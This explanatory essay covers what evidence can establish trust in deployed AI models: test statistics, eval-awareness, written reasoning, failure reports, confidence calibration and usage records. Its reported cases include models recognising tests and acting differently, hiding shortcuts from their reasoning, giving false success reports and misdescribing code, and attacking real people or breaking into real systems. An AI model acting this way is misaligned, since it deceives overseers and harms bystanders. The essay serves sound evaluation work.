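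Other parties may need much less. A company that has thoroughly tested an open-weight model on its own documents may only want to know that its supplier hasn't replaced the model, and a statistical test that costs a few cents could be nearly enough. A military customer in the Pentagon's position could use attestation to confirm that it was running the model it had tested, but this wouldn't show how the model would respond to an unexpected order.

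Regulators face a similar problem when they turn a legal duty into something a machine can check. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, describe a path from a regulation to a specific claim, then to the risks and policies involved, the safeguards, the evidence and an audit. They want software to check the evidence continuously and report whether each claim holds. But before any checking begins, people have to decide whether a duty to be "appropriately accurate" should mean 90% accuracy overall or 90% for every skin colour. Software can't make that choice, and the patient's interests may depend on it more than on the quality of the cryptography.

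Proving more informative statements can narrow the gap. The developer could use attestation or a zero-knowledge proof to show the classifier's accuracy separately for light and dark skin, and a regulator or patients' group could choose the test images. The patient would then have strong evidence for the 80% figure without seeing the model or relying on the developer's word. She would still have to decide whether 80% is good enough for her.

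## What a model's own behaviour can show

Attestation can confirm which model a supplier is running, but people who depend on the model also want to know what it will do. Most of the evidence for this comes from the model's own behaviour: its test results, the reasoning it writes down and its statements about its own work.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system passes 300 safety tests without a failure. A system with failure rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing *n* tests in a row, so one that failed 1% of the time would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, chance of passing all 300. Because that chance is below 5%, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is under 1%.

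In general, if *n* independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

| Tests passed without a failure | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% |
| 3 million | One in a million |

The third row matches a calculation in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), by Sheahan and Carroll of OpenAI. They sampled about 100,000 conversations per model, which gave them a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a failure that occurs in 0.003% of conversations.

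Even a very low failure rate can matter for a popular product. If a chatbot answered 10 million medical questions a day and gave dangerous advice once in a million answers, it would do so ten times a day. A developer would need about three million tests without a failure to support the claim that the rate is no higher than that. In a set of 300 tests, a single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

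The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and that the grader notices every failure. If the 300 tests are 30 questions, each asked in ten slightly different wordings, they may provide little more evidence than 30 tests. If the grader misses half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

The hardest assumption to meet is that the tests resemble real use. A melanoma classifier that classified 300 images of light skin correctly could still misclassify one in five images of dark skin. Language models make the assumption even harder to meet, because they may be able to tell a test from real use.

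### When a model suspects a test

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how easy tests are to recognise. They gave GPT-5.2 records of its own earlier work and asked it to classify each one as a test or real use. They also checked how often the model had written, while doing the work, that its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) was being tested.

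| Source of the records | Classified as a test when asked | Model had reasoned that it was in an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% |

The classifier mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The last column shows that a model can often recognise a test without mentioning it during the task.

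Newer models seem to consider more often whether they are being evaluated. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports on its tests of unreleased models. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one test.

That figure reduces what a clean record can prove. Suppose a model passed 300 tests and suspected a test in 96% of them. Someone who thought it might behave well only when it suspected a test could count just the other 12 runs, and 12 clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 22%. Even those 12 may include suspicions that the model didn't write down. The figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves worse elsewhere, since a model may behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test.

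It matters whether a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, and the evidence is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed its results substantially, for the better if the description was correct and for the worse if it was wrong. For example, a model that thinks a test measures persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in ordinary work.

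A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same model as Mythos 5.2, points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task designed to tempt it into an improper shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". With the same statement, the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

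peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. It may also fit Hsu and Arnesen's result better than it first appears to, since the added sentence told the model what the test measured as well as that it was a test.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes a useful distinction between noticing a test and acting differently because of it. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema argues that Anthropic published little or nothing on whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Readers need that information to decide how far to discount the test results.

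People can explain the same good record in different ways. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than the earlier Mythos 5, but disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness that they were being tested.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can be more informative than the answer. For example, a model might write a program that passes every test, while its reasoning describes a plan to cheat.

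A missing step in a model's written reasoning is weaker evidence than it used to be that the model never took that step. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. For models that AISI had tested earlier, the figure was at most about six minutes. AISI concludes more broadly that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

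Training can also make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that works only on the examples in the test. The model could then avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them in its reasoning.

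Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety report. Over the course of training:

- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was probably growing. If the features in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end. Under that assumption, the number mentioned in the reasoning fell from 89 to about 80, while the number left out rose from 11 to about 46.

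In a comparable run after Google removed the mistake, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and was not part of any model that Google released, so it doesn't show that Gemini hides its shortcuts.

Before training penalised the model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, it lost nothing by mentioning them, so a lack of such mentions was some evidence that it hadn't taken any. After the penalty, a model that cheated without saying so looked the same as one that didn't cheat. Any signal stops separating good from bad when both can easily send it. Google cites this training run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A buyer who wants to use a model's reasoning as evidence therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model, which an auditor with access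 to training records might be able to check.

### Admitting failure

An AI agent that says "I couldn't finish this because a file was missing" is giving its user something valuable. But counting such admissions can be misleading. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks failed | 11 | 20 |
| Failures admitted | 10 | 2 |
| Tasks reported as finished | 90 | 98 |
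| Share of those really finished | 99% | 82% |

Agent B reports fewer failures and seems more capable, but almost one in five of its reports of success is false. To tell the agents apart, someone has to know which tasks really failed. A tester can arrange this by creating an obstacle, such as deleting a file the agent needs, and then checking whether the agent reports the problem.

When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it reported that in two tests the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, although they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. A model can therefore become better behaved in some ways but less informative, and a user's experience may depend on the product as well as the model.

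peralice's experience shows how convincing a false report can be. Fable 5.2 seemed so honest that when an automated grader marked some of its work as cheating, peralice first suspected that the grader was faulty. In fact, the model had described its programs as using slightly different numbers from the ones in the code, which changed what the programs did.

Asking a model how it would behave isn't a dependable check. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its test. In simulated versions of the test, the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

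### Stated confidence

A model's stated confidence is easier to check than a promise, because anyone who has the correct answers to enough questions can compare that confidence with how often the model is right. About 90% of the answers a model gives with 90% confidence should be right. If only 75% are, the model is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

A model's stated confidence can match its accuracy and still be of little help. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 75 right. The first states 75% confidence every time. The second states 95% for 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and 45% for the other 40, of which 18 are right. Both models' stated confidence matches their accuracy, but only the second model's helps a user decide which answers to check. A user who checked the 40 low-confidence answers would find 22 of the 25 mistakes.

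Stated confidence, unlike the mentions of shortcuts in Google's training run, can stay informative when developers reward it, provided that they score it against the truth. One method sets the penalty at (*c* − *x*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *x* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21, while claiming certainty gives 0.30. Under this rule, the model minimises its average penalty by stating its true chance of being right, but the developer needs to know the right answers. If the developer instead rewarded answers that users liked, the model might learn to sound sure. Research by Steyvers and colleagues suggests that people already tend to overestimate how accurate models are.

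Outsiders also have trouble detecting when a model hides its doubts. Sheahan and Carroll tried to predict how common various failures would be in real use, including "concealed uncertainty". When the grader couldn't see the model's reasoning, which outside evaluators usually can't see either, the prediction error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, the largest increase for any failure they tracked.

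### Records from real use

Records of real use avoid the problem of whether a test resembles real use, at least for the customers and period they cover. They can also improve later tests. After several incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It found that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

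Developers can also use these records to make testable predictions about a new model. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counted various kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. After OpenAI released the new model, the researchers used the same grader on real conversations with it and compared the rates.

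For failures that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, this method predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for tests made from deliberately difficult prompts. But overall, it forecast GPT-5.4's failure rates no better than assuming that nothing would change. Its worst miss was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

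A developer that published such forecasts before each release would risk some embarrassment if they were wrong, so the forecasts would be better evidence than a general assurance of safety. But the developer also holds the user conversations that show whether the forecasts were right. Sheahan and Carroll say outside evaluators generally can't see these conversations because they are private.

Outsiders can partly make up for this with public data. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to a chatbot. When Williams and colleagues repeated their method with WildChat, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's private data, which is surprisingly good for such old conversations. But WildChat hardly covers tasks where a model uses tools or works for a long time, and Sheahan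 and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for the failures most closely connected with such work.

A developer can hold the records and still miss what is in them. In July 2026, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Staff found them while preparing files for METR, the outside evaluator, so the outside request helped before METR had read anything. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, and found no other incidents as serious.

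A developer's records may also leave out the customers who most need the evidence. Williams and colleagues excluded ChatGPT's business version, conversations with attached files, and models that companies had built into their own products. A hospital using a model in one of those ways couldn't assume the reported failure rates apply to its patients.

The hospital may hold better evidence. A transcript can show that a chatbot called a mole harmless, but the biopsy result that proves the chatbot wrong is in the patient's medical record. The hospital could compare transcripts with records for hundreds of patients, and an auditor or regulator could check the comparison under suitable privacy rules. A patient deciding whether to believe the chatbot can usually see only their own conversation.
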